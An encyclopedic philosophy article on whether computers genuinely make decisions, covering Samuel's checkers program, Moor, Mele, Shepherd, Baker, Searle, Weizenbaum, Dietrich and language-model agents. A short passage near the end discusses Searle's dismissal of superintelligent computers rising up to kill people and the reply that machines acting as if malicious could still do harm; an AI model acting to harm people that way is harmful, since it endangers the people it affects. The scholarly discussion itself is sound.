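# Whether computers make decisions or are only described as making them

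## What deciding is, and the cases in dispute

Whether computers make decisions is a question in the philosophy of action, the branch of philosophy that studies the difference between doing something and merely having it happen. In everyday speech, people say that a chess program decided to give up its queen or that a bank's software decided to refuse a loan. Philosophers disagree about whether such statements can be literally true or are only a convenient way of describing machinery that decides nothing. The disagreement matters in practice because some legal rights depend on whether an authority has made a decision. It also raises the theoretical question of whether decisions exist apart from the minds that describe them.

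In 1959 Arthur Samuel, then at IBM, described a program that played checkers in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. The philosopher James Moor concluded in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that Samuel's program decides on its moves.

From the current position the program generates every legal move, then the possible replies, then the replies to those. It normally goes at least three moves deep, counting both sides' moves, and never more than twenty. It gives each position at the end of these lines a score, for which Samuel used a sum of weighted terms:

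$$S = c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + \dots + c_nx_n$$

Each $x_i$ measures some property of the position, such as one side's advantage in pieces, and each $c_i$ fixes how much that property counts.

The program works backwards from the positions it might reach, assuming that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the machine. It cannot just aim for the position with the highest score, because the opponent would have to cooperate in reaching it. Suppose it has two moves. After the first, the opponent can reply so as to leave a score of +50 or −20; after the second, +7 or +3. The first move is then worth −20 and the second +3, so the program makes the second, even though the first could have led to +50. Programmers call this procedure minimax. The program also learns by adjusting its scoring from game to game, and Samuel reported that eight or ten hours of machine play could be enough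 for a program to outplay the person who wrote it.

Samuel described his project as getting a computer to behave in a way that people would call learning if a human being or an animal did it, and he declined to go into the philosophy. A few pages later, though, he wrote without comment that the program "decides" on its next move.

### Moor's two senses of making a decision

Moor begins by distinguishing two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means selecting one course of action, however the selection came about. Someone who picks a card for a magician has made a decision in this sense, even if nothing led up to the choice. In the broad sense, making a decision also includes finding the possible courses of action and weighing them against each other before selecting one.

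Moor uses this distinction to state the sceptic's position. A sceptic can grant that computers make decisions in the narrow sense, in which flipping a coin can count as making one, and still deny that a computer is the kind of thing that investigates and evaluates alternatives. Moor agrees that the word "decides" sometimes means little when applied to computers. When a programmer says that the computer "decides" whether two strings of characters match, this may be only jargon. His counterexample to the sceptic is the checkers program. To play well, it has to analyse the situation, find the available moves, evaluate them, and select one on the basis of that evaluation. Each step corresponds to a part of Samuel's design, and Moor calls the whole process a paradigm of decision making. He thinks the polynomial makes no difference, because a human player could score positions in the same way,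 only much more slowly.

He also considers the view that people decide and merely use computers to do it. He argues that this confuses the power to make decisions with the ability to make them. Only one person at a time has the power to make the decisions of a United States president, although many people may have the ability. Citizens use the president to make decisions, and the president is still a decision maker. This answers the objection that computers cannot be deciding because people use them, but it shows only that something people use can make decisions, not that everything they use, such as a calculator, does so.

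Whether the program decides on its moves does not depend on how well it plays, since bad players decide on their moves too. Moor reports that it beat a human champion, but adds that a single win does not establish competence. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel conceded that a later version still could not outplay checker masters.

Moor takes the most trouble over the objection that deciding has to be conscious. He answers that people are often unaware of their own decision making. They choose food and clothes without knowing why, and advertisers pay for research into influences that buyers do not notice. A driver in heavy traffic can make a string of complex decisions while thinking about something else. Moor concludes that awareness cannot be essential to deciding, since people's awareness of their decisions ranges from full to none.

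The examples don't fully support his claim. The shopper is unaware of what caused the decision but may be aware of having made it. The driver is a better example, if what the driver does in traffic counts as deciding, which the next group of philosophers would question. Both are also conscious beings, so a critic can still claim that only a conscious being can decide, even if it is not conscious of each decision. Some philosophers also hold that deciding has a feel of its own. Uriah Kriegel, whose view is the subject of *Kriegel on the Phenomenology of Action*, describes it as an attitude of commitment with an impatient quality, a slight tension that lasts until the person begins to act. If that feeling is part of a decision, look-ahead and scoring alone are not enough for one.

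### Deciding as forming an intention

Moor took his account of deciding from ordinary usage. Philosophers of action have developed a more exact one for people. Alfred Mele (2018), in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, defines deciding to do something as a momentary action of forming an intention to do it. An intention, in this literature, is a state of being settled on doing something, which guides later thought and action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that most philosophers of action now think intentions are more than combinations of beliefs and desires, because of their separate role in planning and in starting and guiding what people do. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Aspects of Agency* quotes an older formulation of Mele's, in which the person settles upon an action and thereby enters a state of being settled upon it.

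Mele adds that decisions are responses to uncertainty about what to do, so without uncertainty there is no decision. When he arrived at his office in the morning, he unlocked the door intentionally but did not decide to unlock it. He had no doubt about what to do, and the intention came to him without any act of forming it. On this account, Moor's driver may likewise brake and change lanes intentionally and perhaps decide nothing, which would remove much of the evidence that people decide without noticing. A driver who hesitates between two exits and settles on one while absorbed in a conversation would be a better example for Moor.

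Mele's definition is narrower than Moor's broad sense because it leaves out deliberation, and more demanding than the narrow sense because it requires the selection to produce an intention. Andrei Buckareff, in *Two-Way Powers as Derivative Powers*, accepts that a practical decision is the forming of an intention in order to settle an uncertainty, but he allows the act to last for a whole episode of deliberation. Part of the trouble is that "decision" can refer both to a process and to its product, as the computer scientist Jan Bergstra points out in *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (2018). He reserves the word for the act and calls the storable information it produces a decision outcome.

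If deciding is something a person does, the person ought to have some control over it. Joshua Shepherd's *Deciding as Intentional Action* (2014) shows why this control is hard to explain. Ordinarily an intention guides an action by specifying it. When the basketball player Magic Johnson drove to the basket meaning to take a hook shot, he knew what success would look like and could adjust his movements to match. A person who has not yet decided intends only to decide what to do, and that intention does not favour one answer over another. Intending to decide on whatever is best does not help either, because the person still has to find out what is best. Deliberation can also change the preferences that went into it, as when picturing one option brings on an unexpected disgust.

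One way out is to deny that decisions are actions. Galen Strawson, whom Shepherd quotes, calls the step from reasons to choice a "distinctively rational reflex", and Wayne Wu is open to the idea that deciding is the automatic culmination of a longer activity. Shepherd's own solution is to treat deliberation as a skill. A dancer who improvises has a stock of movements and fits them to the music without planning each one. Someone who deliberates likewise has a stock of mental operations, such as imagining, comparing and hypothesising, and the general intention to decide what to do starts and guides them. Forming an intention is another of these operations, which the person performs when they recognise that the moment is right. The content of the decision comes from whichever plan, or reason for a plan, holds their attention then.

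The account is plausible, though the evidence for it is indirect. Shepherd cites neurofeedback experiments, in which people who see or hear a live signal of their own brain activity learn to alter it at will. These experiments support the claim that people control mental operations in something like the way they control their limbs, but they do not isolate deciding from other mental operations.

If Strawson is right that human decisions arise automatically, then the fact that the checkers program's selection arises automatically at the end of a calculation is no reason to deny that it decides. If Shepherd is right, a decider has to steer its own deliberation and end it at a suitable point. Samuel's program does have rules for ending its search, since it looks further ahead when a capture is pending and stops when the position is quiet. But Samuel set the thresholds and could change them by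 hand.

Shepherd also asks what a system needs in order to deliberate, and takes two conditions from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. The system must be able to combine its representations into new ones, and it must be able to form them without a prompt from its surroundings. He adds that the process must pursue a goal, since a system that called up representations at random would only be daydreaming. The checkers program does better on these conditions than one might expect, though only within that one game. To find a good move, it generates and examines positions that are not on the board, most of which never will be.

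### Deciding that and deciding to

"Decide" is also ambiguous in a way that matters for machines. In his lecture notes *Free Will V*, Richard Holton (2009) distinguishes deciding *that* an action is best from deciding *to* do it. The first is a judgement, which leaves the person with a belief, and the second is a choice, which leaves the person with an intention.

Extending an example of Shepherd's shows the difference between deciding that an option is best and deciding to take it. Dave is standing in front of the milk in a supermarket. He would enjoy whole milk on his cereal, but he wants to lose weight and has promised his wife to stop buying it. Suppose he thinks it over and decides that skimmed milk is the best thing to buy. He may still decide to buy whole milk, knowing that he thinks it is the worse choice, a failing philosophers call akrasia. He can also decide to buy skimmed milk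 without having decided that it is best, for example if the shop is about to close and he cannot work out how the promise and the diet weigh against the pleasure.

Holton thinks this last situation explains why people need a capacity for choice. Finding the best option usually takes more time and effort than they can spare, so they must be able to settle on something without ranking the options. He denies that this makes choice the same as picking at random. People pick when they know their method is effectively random. When they choose, they may be drawing on skills they cannot explain, as experienced fire-fighters and neonatal nurses do, and they often judge the option to be best only afterwards. Mele, by contrast, counts arbitrary picking as deciding. In his published paper, *The Act of Choice*, Holton also claims that a person's prior beliefs and desires do not determine the choice. He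 takes this to be compatible with determinism, since something else about the person may determine the choice.

Samuel's program has no gap of this kind in ordinary play, because it makes whichever move has the best backed-up score. Early on, the program had difficulty with two kings against one, a winning position. Every line it examined led to a win, so all its moves scored the same and it could wander about without finishing the game. A person would just choose one of the direct lines. Samuel instead refined the ranking by having the program shrink each score slightly for every move it carried the score back, so that quick wins ranked above slow ones. On Holton's picture, one could say that the program only ever decides that a move is best, and that the machinery then carries the move out with no choice in between. Whether the program still counts as deciding what to do depends on whether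 deciding requires such a choice, or whether people only need the capacity to choose because their rankings so often fail to identify a single best option.

### Features of a decision

Five features recur in these accounts, with different authors insisting on different ones.

- Options: more than one course of action is open to the system. In what sense this can be true of a machine whose every step follows from the one before needs an explanation of its own.
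- Weighing: the system compares the options by their merits or their likely results.
- Settling: the process comes to an end in one option, where before it was uncertain which option that would be.
- Commitment: the selection persists as an intention, or as something that does an intention's work, and guides what the system does next.
- Control: the system steers the process, including when it stops.

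Moor's narrow sense of deciding requires little beyond settling, and his broad sense adds options and weighing. Mele's definition requires settling and commitment but not much weighing. Shepherd's account is largely about control.

Moor's discussion leaves out commitment, and Samuel's checkers program has at best a little of it. After making a move, the program waits for the reply and starts its calculation again from the new position. Samuel describes no plan that it carries from one turn to the next. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026), a paper on people's experience of deciding in the age of generative AI, describes commitment as the passage from several candidate intentions to one that the person selects and maintains. The program selects a move but hardly maintains it, which is clearest when it follows a recorded game between masters. It selects a move in the usual way and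 reports it, then makes the recorded move instead, notes how the two compare, and goes on to the next position. In the narrow sense, it has made a decision that it does not carry out, and nothing in the machine resists or needs revising. A person who had decided on one move and then had to play another would at least have to change their mind.

### Five test cases

The simplest case is a thermostat, which compares a room's temperature with a set value and switches the heating on or off. An observer can list two options for it, but the thermostat does not compare their merits and never has anything to resolve. The observer can still predict its behavior by attributing to it a belief about the temperature and a desire to change it, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance.

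A lookup table is a stored list that pairs every situation with a response. A complete table for checkers would be enormous. Samuel estimated that exploring every line of play would involve some $10^{40}$ choices of move and take $10^{21}$ centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. His program did contain a partial table. It saved positions from past games with their scores, and when one came up again in its look-ahead, it used the saved score instead of recalculating it. So some of the weighing behind a move had been done in an earlier game. With a complete table, whoever or whatever filled in the entries would have done all of the weighing beforehand.

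The third case is the checkers program. Besides the doubts about commitment and control, it raises the question of whose goal it pursues. The program treats having more pieces than the opponent as an advantage because Samuel gave that term of the polynomial a positive sign. He remarks that with the sign reversed, the same program would play the version of the game in which players try to lose their pieces, and would learn to play it increasingly well.

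Developers now often connect language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, to software that carries out commands. Suppose a user asks such a system to replace a cancelled flight. The model produces text that lists the available flights, compares their prices and arrival times, and names one. It then produces a command to book that flight, which the software carries out. All five features seem to be present. The sentence naming the flight also stays in the text from which the model continues, so it can shape later steps much as an intention would. However, the written comparison may not be the process that led to the command, in which case it is not evidence of weighing. The network also produces its text in small pieces, each selected from several candidates, so it is unclear which of these selections, if any, is the decision to book.

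The last case is an official letter that software generates without anyone reading it, such as a tax office's notice that it has decided to charge interest. In Bergstra's terms the letter looks like a decision outcome, but he warns against inferring from a result's appearance that someone or something decided it. Moor gives a related example in which a company announces that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff. The computer has only worked out which 20 per cent of the employees have the least seniority. Somebody else chose the figure and the rule, which the company conceals by attributing the decision to the computer. In the tax case, nobody may have made a decision about the particular taxpayer, and courts have had to rule on whether the letter still counts as a decision.

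### Three answers and two kinds of criterion

There are three answers to the general question. The first, which is Moor's, is that some computers do decide. The second is that none do, because deciding requires something computers lack, such as consciousness, understanding or goals of their own. People who give either answer usually assume realism about decisions, the view that whether a system decides does not depend on anyone describing it that way. The third answer drops this assumption and holds that there is no fact about whether the checkers program decides beyond the descriptions people find useful or natural to give.

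Moor sides with the realists, writing that computer activity in some contexts simply is decision making. But in a footnote he observes that a computer is, on one level, only a physical system. He adds that people must interpret its activity symbolically even to say that it is doing arithmetic, and that they can do so in many ways. A critic may therefore ask why deciding would not need an interpreter too.

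A test for whether a system makes decisions can use a behavioural or an internal criterion. A behavioural criterion concerns only what the system does, or would do, in various circumstances, while an internal criterion concerns the processes inside the system that produce its behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a roughly corresponding division over mental states in general. Instrumentalists hold that it is appropriate to credit a system with beliefs and desires when doing so yields successful predictions of its behaviour. Most defenders of the standard causal theory of action hold that it is appropriate only if the system has the right internal states with the right content.

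Moor uses both kinds of evidence without quite saying so. He thinks that performance can be enough to judge how competent a computer is, and that looking inside is not strictly necessary. He counts the reasons a system gives as part of its performance, along with its record. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, recommended antibiotics by applying more than 200 rules and could report how it had reached its conclusions; in a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable. But his case that the checkers program decides in the broad sense rests on its internal look-ahead and evaluation of positions, which a record of its moves would not show.

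Internal evidence has its own difficulty, which Moor also noticed. One can nearly always say either that a computer reaches its decisions on the same basis as a person or that it does not, depending on how one describes the activity. The checkers program looks a few moves ahead, as people do, but it also adds up the terms of a polynomial, which people do not. An internal criterion therefore has to specify the level of description at which the resemblance counts. It can then distinguish systems that a behavioural criterion cannot. For example, a complete lookup table compiled from the checkers program would make all the same moves without looking ahead.

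## Arguments that a computer lacks the mind that deciding needs

A sceptic can accept everything Samuel reported about his checkers program and still deny that it decides. On this view, the program does search and score, but deciding requires a mind, and the machine has none. Sceptics disagree about what is missing. Lynne Rudder Baker thought it was a first-person point of view, John Searle thought it was meaning, and Joseph Weizenbaum thought that for some tasks it was judgement. All three views face the difficulty that a requirement strict enough to exclude computers may also exclude dogs, infants and adults who act without stopping to think.

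### A first-person point of view

Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argues from three premises:

1. An agent must be able to formulate intentions.
2. To formulate intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.

She concludes that machines are not agents. If deciding is forming an intention, as Mele holds, they do not decide either.

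Baker treats the first premise as a definition. For the second, she relies on the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that intending is a disposition to think, and endorse, thoughts such as "I shall do A". No name or description can replace the "I" in such a thought. In Baker's example, kidnappers abandon J. Johnson, a New York multimillionaire, with no memory of his life. When he reads in the newspaper about the missing J. Johnson, he believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Later he wins the lottery and reads that J. Johnson's business empire has collapsed, so he believes that he is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not. Since he can hold either belief without the other, they are different beliefs, even though both are about the same man.

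In defending the third premise, Baker grants that computers can have internal states with content, and so thoughts in a weak sense, but denies that they can think of themselves as themselves. A computer can print "I am in state S", but this doesn't show that it has such a thought, since a bottle of poison can also carry the label "Don't drink me". When Smith complains of heartburn, she may be wrong that it is heartburn, but she can't be wrong that she is the one who feels it. Baker thinks a computer could be wrong about whose state it is reporting. She imagines a machine, Q, that tells itself apart from another machine, R, when answering third-person questions, but answers every first-person question as if it were R.

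The example does not establish her conclusion. By her own account, a printed "I" always refers to the machine that prints it, so Q's answers are false statements about Q. Similarly, when the farmhand Johnson is wrong about his own wealth, he is still talking about himself.

She also argues that no programmer could supply the missing perspective. A program applies rules to information, and no rule leads from third-person facts about someone to the first-person belief that one is that person. Oedipus, for example, knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, yet he did not conclude that he was the killer. But children acquire first-person beliefs, and on Baker's own view they cannot have inferred their first ones from third-person facts. A machine whose circuits follow rules need not acquire such beliefs by inference either. Moor had similarly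 argued against Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI on whom Baker draws, that what looks lawless at one level may be lawful at another.

The argument depends on its second premise, because if intentions do not require this perspective, machines can lack it and still decide. Don Berkich (2018) attacks this premise in *Machine Intentions*, using Donald Davidson's account of intention. On that account, a person does one thing with the intention of doing another if they favour the second, believe that the first will accomplish it, and act because of this attitude and belief, which must cause the action in the right way. Suppose Smith boards a plane marked "London", meaning to fly to England. The plane is heading for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England. Smith's beliefs and wishes led him to England, but only by luck.

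This account includes no thought containing "I". Baker could reply that Smith must at least believe that he himself will reach England. Berkich answers that a system needs only a belief that is in fact about itself, which requires self-representation but not self-consciousness. He imagines Thog, a caveman who would lose seconds if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" before fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger. The example is a little unfair to Baker, who says that people can intend things without putting them into words. Still, Thog clearly needs some representation of where he is in relation to the tree and the tiger, and it is much less clear why he also needs the capacity for self-conscious thought.

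Berkich's machine example is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told them where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground, compared possible routes by obstacles and slopes, and planned their movements accordingly. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and concedes that someone would still have to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires. The rovers go further than Samuel's program in one respect, because the route they select guides what they do next. But the definition Berkich takes from Davidson covers acting with an intention, and does not describe the state a person is left in after deciding today what to do next week.

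He also objects that Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. It would fit a wind-up toy car that follows a route cut into a plastic disc, but other machines gather information through sensors, learn by trial and error and generate their own programs. This answers the complaint that a machine has only what its programmer put in, but it does not close Baker's gap, because sensors may only supply more third-person information.

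Baker's argument still counts human decisions made without reflection as decisions, because she requires the capacity for first-person thought, not an actual first-person thought each time. But in 1981 she held that dogs and chimpanzees, though they do things intentionally, cannot entertain propositions and so cannot formulate the thoughts that full agency requires. Taken strictly, this implies that a dog that hesitates between two paths never decides on one.

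She later relaxed the requirement. Berkich reports that she came to credit infants and animals with a "rudimentary" first-person perspective, which is enough for a minimal kind of agency. A dog that wants its bone and digs where the bone is buried reasons from its own point of view, though it has no concept of itself. A rover also plans from its own location. Anyone who wants to count the dog as an agent but not the rover therefore needs another difference between them, and an obvious candidate is that the dog really wants the bone.

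### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

Searle's work offers an account of that difference. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". A belief that it is raining has this property, as do a fear of dogs and an intention to go home. Intentions are only one example of it, despite the similar name.

Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), uses three remarks about thirst to distinguish original, derived and as-if intentionality. A person who truthfully says "I am thirsty" has a desire to drink. That desire has original intentionality, which Searle calls "intrinsic", because it does not depend on how anyone uses or describes the person. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" really means that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Someone who calls an unwatered lawn thirsty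 is speaking figuratively. The lawn has only as-if intentionality, which Searle insists is not a kind of intentionality.

Applied to decisions, his view yields this argument:

1. A system decides only if it has beliefs, desires or intentions with original intentionality.
2. A program works on symbols by their form alone, and form is not enough to give them meaning.
3. Nothing else about a computer gives its symbols any meaning beyond what its designers and users give them.

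A computer therefore decides only in the sense in which the lawn is thirsty.

Searle supports the second premise with his Chinese room. He argues that he could carry out by hand every step of a program for understanding Chinese without understanding a word of the language. In Searle (1990), *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he claims only that the program "by itself" cannot constitute a mind. A computer also has hardware, a history and sometimes sensors, so the argument depends on the third premise, which the Chinese room does not establish.

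He also argues against people who reject the distinction between original and as-if intentionality. He quotes a pharmacology article that credits the gut wall with a "highly developed decision making ability", which he takes to be an obvious metaphor. If it were literal, he thinks, everything would have a mind. A falling stone covers the distance $S = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, so it behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following a rule to get there.

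This is an objection to anyone who attributes beliefs and desires to whatever behaves regularly. It does not apply to Moor, because a stone neither finds alternatives nor compares them, and so does not decide even in his broad sense. Dennett rejects the distinction itself, for people as well as machines.

Some philosophers distinguish the meaning a state has of its own from the meaning users give it, but think computers can have the first kind. They usually rely on causal or functional accounts of meaning. On a causal account, a state is about whatever reliably causes it. On a functional account, a state is a belief because of how it combines with other states to produce behaviour. Neither requires a user to supply the meaning, so a computer's states could have meaning of their own on either account.

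The main problem for causal accounts is explaining error. The coin tester in a vending machine responds to physical properties, so it may accept a worthless metal disc that shares those properties with a coin. The tester seems to have mistaken the disc for a coin, but nothing inside it makes its state about coins in particular, and only the owner's purposes make accepting the disc a mistake. A common answer is that a state means what evolution or learning selected it to indicate. Samuel's program is an in-between case on this view, because he chose the terms of its scoring and learning adjusted their weights. A network that developed its own internal distinctions during training would have a better claim to original intentionality, although a critic could still trace the standard of error to the people who chose the training goal.

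The philosopher Louise Antony (2012) accepts a functional account and still agrees with Searle about the computers of the time. Asked on a philosophy website whether a computer waiting for a signal intends to run its code, she replied that the delay is irrelevant. On her account, an intention is the product of a desire for something and a belief about how to get it. Beliefs and desires are functional states involving representations, and she sees no reason why a computer could not have them in principle. But the representations must have genuine meaning, and existing computers used merely formal ones, whose meaning designers and users supplied. On this view, the third premise was true of those computers but could become false of later ones.

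Searle's argument does not exclude animals. He holds that humans and some other animals have original intentionality as part of their biological nature, and he is unsure only about cases such as grasshoppers and fleas. He thinks it is simply a fact that certain animals get thirsty, which fits his realism about the world, a view he counts among "the essential presuppositions of any sane philosophy" (quoted in Quillette, 2025). He also says that behaviour is evidence of another creature's mind only because it is connected with the creature's causal structure. This internal criterion favours dogs over computers if the relevant structure is biological, but a defender of functional accounts would deny that it is.

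### Whether the computing itself needs an observer

In 1990 Searle added a more radical argument. If it is right, the weighing that Moor found inside the checkers program is not really inside it:

1. A physical process is a computation only if its states count as symbols, such as 0s and 1s.
2. Being a symbol is not a physical property like mass. A state is a symbol only because someone treats it as one.
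3. So nothing computes except relative to an observer.

In the Chinese room argument, Searle accepts that a computer manipulates symbols but denies that this gives them meaning. Here he denies that the machine contains any symbols until someone interprets it. A multiplication such as six times eight can be analysed into repeated additions, and then into operations on 0s and 1s. Searle says that defenders of the computer model of the mind readily admit that the multiplication depends on an observer's interpretation, but treat the 0s and 1s as really there. He thinks they should admit the same about every level, including the 0s and 1s.

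Searle's best-known illustration is the wall behind him. It contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, a word-processing program, so by the usual definition the wall is running WordStar. Searle accepts that a stricter definition that requires causal relations between the program's states would probably exclude the wall, but he thinks the second premise would still hold. People might find a natural object with the shape of a chair, but it would not function as a chair until someone used it or regarded it as one.

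The premise is plausible for labels, since whether four volts stands for 1 or 0 is a convention, but it is less plausible for the causal structure underneath. If the machine running Samuel's program had stored a higher score for a different move, it would have made that move, whether or not anyone was watching. Nobody can change a score "stored" in the wall and get a different move out of it. Searle can accept this, since he allows that people discover patterns of events in nature and denies only that discovering such a pattern is discovering a computation.

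But an account of deciding may not need the word "computation". It may need only that what the machine selects depends on which state it is in. The remaining dispute is whether those states are about the merits of the moves, which is the earlier problem of meaning. In *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996), Ronald Endicott likewise separates the claim that symbols are observer-relative from the claim that symbols are not enough for meaning, and disputes Searle's arguments for the first. Preston, another commentator, notes that Searle concedes less in the new argument than in the Chinese room to people who think the mind is computational.

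Searle applies the argument to brains as well. He holds that the visual system computes nothing in its own right, any more than a nail computes how far to travel into a board. In his view, a person doing long division does compute, because that person consciously follows the rules.

Searle's view can still allow for decisions people make without thinking about them. His *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* requires only that a mental state be accessible to consciousness in principle, not that it be conscious at the time. A driver who settles on an exit while absorbed in conversation can pass this test, since the intention could come to mind. Comparisons in the driver's brain that could never become conscious would not be mental, so they would not be weighing in the sense that Searle denies to computers. If much human choice depends on such comparisons, his view implies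 that people have real intentions but reach them with less deliberation than they suppose.

### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote in 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist by inserting the user's words into prepared questions. He was astonished that people credited it with empathy and a personality, as Rainer Rehak recounts in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2025). In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum contrasted deciding, which a programmer can reduce to calculation, with choosing, which takes judgement. Holton uses "choosing" differently, since his chooser can settle on an option without judging it best.

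Moor quotes the passage in which Weizenbaum applies his view to judges and psychiatrists. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Judging a legal case or a patient's state of mind properly requires a basis in human concerns.
2. Whatever intelligence a computer acquires is alien to human concerns.
3. So even a computer's correct decisions in these matters rest on bases that people should not accept.
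4. People should not delegate a task to something whose bases for deciding they should not accept.

Weizenbaum concludes that nobody ought to delegate such tasks to computers. He says outright that computers "can make judicial decisions", so he agrees with Moor that they can decide in the narrow sense. But he also holds that computers cannot choose in his sense, because they are necessarily alien to human concerns. That claim rests on the second premise, which he presents as too obvious to need an argument.

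Moor replies that Weizenbaum confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. An outside doctor may make better medical decisions for a community than any of its members, and a computer that never has an infection may be good at deciding how to treat one. Moor also distinguishes two meanings of "basis". If it means the machine's internal operation, a difference from human thought does not make the result worse. If it means the justification the machine offers, people can examine it, and they might find in it legal precedents or a theory of justice as good as any expert's.

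The reply works better for medicine than for the courts. Whether an antibiotic cures a patient does not depend on who prescribed it, but a defendant may have a reasonable claim to be judged by someone who can understand what a prison sentence is like and answer for imposing it. That would be a good reason not to delegate sentencing to a machine, however well it performed, but it would not show that the machine had failed to decide. Similarly, Moor would never let computers decide what people's basic goals and values should be. His reason is that people want computers to serve human ends, not that computers would be unable to make those decisions.

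Weizenbaum's contrast does not rule out decisions by animals, since a dog can decide where to dig without being fit to judge a trial. It also does not rule out a judge's quick, unreflective ruling, provided the ruling draws on the judge's experience of living among other people.

### Whether language models have beliefs

Language models have revived all of these arguments, partly because they can produce the justifications that Moor asked for. Rehak holds that present AI systems have no agency "in a meaningful sense". His argument has two premises:

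1. Agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility.
2. AI systems have their aims set from outside, represent nothing internally, and behave deterministically except where developers have built in randomness.

The first premise is so demanding that it would exclude Moor's absent-minded driver and, if responsibility is a strict condition, dogs and small children. Determinism raises a separate problem about options. The point about aims is also weaker than it looks. Mission control set the rovers' destination, but the rovers still had to find a route, and an employee who carries out someone else's project makes decisions along the way.

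Rehak's argument depends mostly on the remaining claim, which is about internal representation. He bases it on the fact that language models produce their output one likely word at a time. He argues that the output recombines forms from the training texts, and that what those forms mean cannot matter to the system. He infers that such systems cannot lie, because a liar has to know the truth. Baker had also denied, in 1981, that machines could lie, arguing instead that lying takes an intention to deceive. But knowing that a network predicts the next word does not show how it does so. Predicting the next move in a written record of a checkers game, for example, might be easier for a system that kept track of the board.

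Some philosophers argue that language models do have the representations that beliefs require. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein conclude that language models meet key conditions of causal, informational and other theories of representation. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires involve. Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini go further in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), arguing that language agents have beliefs and desires according to leading theories of both. These agents store plans and memories as text and feed them back to a language model when it has to act.

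A sceptic can use Searle's distinction to answer that the stored sentence "the user must arrive by noon" has derived intentionality, because it means what it does through English speakers' use of it. A defender can reply that the sentence also affects what the system does, since the system would book a different flight if the sentence read "by midnight". On a functional account, that role can make the sentence something like a belief of the system's own, while for Searle, still only people would understand it.

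Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes Searle as denying that superintelligent computers would have any "motivation", "autonomy" or "agency", and as concluding that there is no real danger of their rising up to kill people. Searle allowed that behaviour is enough for many purposes. In a passage that a participant quotes in *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), an online discussion, he asks who would care whether a computer that flies aeroplanes is conscious. But he thought a malicious motive would have to be real before anyone needed to fear it.

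Another comment in the discussion points out that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent. This is a good answer to Searle's reassurance, since a machine that only acts as if it wanted to do harm can still do harm. But doing harm does not show that the machine has decided anything, since things that make no decisions, such as floods, also do harm.

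Rehak's practical worry is that talk of machine agency diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build and use these systems. Moor's example of the layoffs shows how that can happen. But people can hold those organisations responsible without denying that machines decide, just as an employer can be answerable for an employee's decision.

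## How a deterministic machine can have options

Baker, Searle and Weizenbaum all assumed that people make decisions, and asked what computers lack. In *Computationalism* (1990), Eric Dietrich argued that if cognition consists in computing functions, neither people nor computers make decisions. On the same assumption, he thought both people and computers have states that are about things, so he disagreed with Searle about meaning as well. This hypothesis, called computationalism, may be false, and Dietrich wanted to show what its supporters would have to give up.

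### Dietrich's argument that nobody decides

Dietrich starts from what he takes to be the ordinary view of deciding. He can keep writing his paper or watch football on television. Football would be relaxing and fun, but he has a duty to write, which he owes to himself, to people he has made promises to, and to philosophers and cognitive scientists. He weighs these reasons and sees that the duties outweigh the fun. On the ordinary view, he still has not decided until he chooses to write by an act of will. Without that act, he would just sit at his monitor and type nothing.

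A program would do the same job with a branching instruction, which runs one procedure if a condition is true and another if it is false:

$$B(c) = \begin{cases} f_1 & \text{if } c \text{ is true} \\ f_2 & \text{if } c \text{ is false} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the condition that his duties outweigh his desire for fun, $f_1$ is the procedure for working on the paper, and $f_2$ is the procedure for watching football. The system's starting state and instructions determine whether $c$ is true, and if it is, $f_1$ runs automatically. In the program, the result of the comparison is enough to produce the action, without the will that was supposed to connect the two in a person. If people are computers of some kind, the same is true of them. "Humans do not choose," Dietrich concludes, "they merely compute."

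Some philosophers told him that this was just another argument for determinism. He replied that his aim was to explain cognition scientifically, and that science should do so without the will if it can. But the argument combines two claims, that the system's state settles the outcome and that the will plays no part in it. Either can be true without the other. If a machine tossed a coin to choose between $f_1$ and $f_2$, its state would not settle the outcome, but a will would still play no part.

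The obvious difficulty is that some decisions take effort, as when a person ranks duty below fun but writes the paper anyway. Dietrich answers that if the branching instruction explains what this person does, then they did not rank duty lower. This answer is too hasty because it rules out by definition cases like that of Dave, who thinks skimmed milk is the better buy but takes the whole milk.

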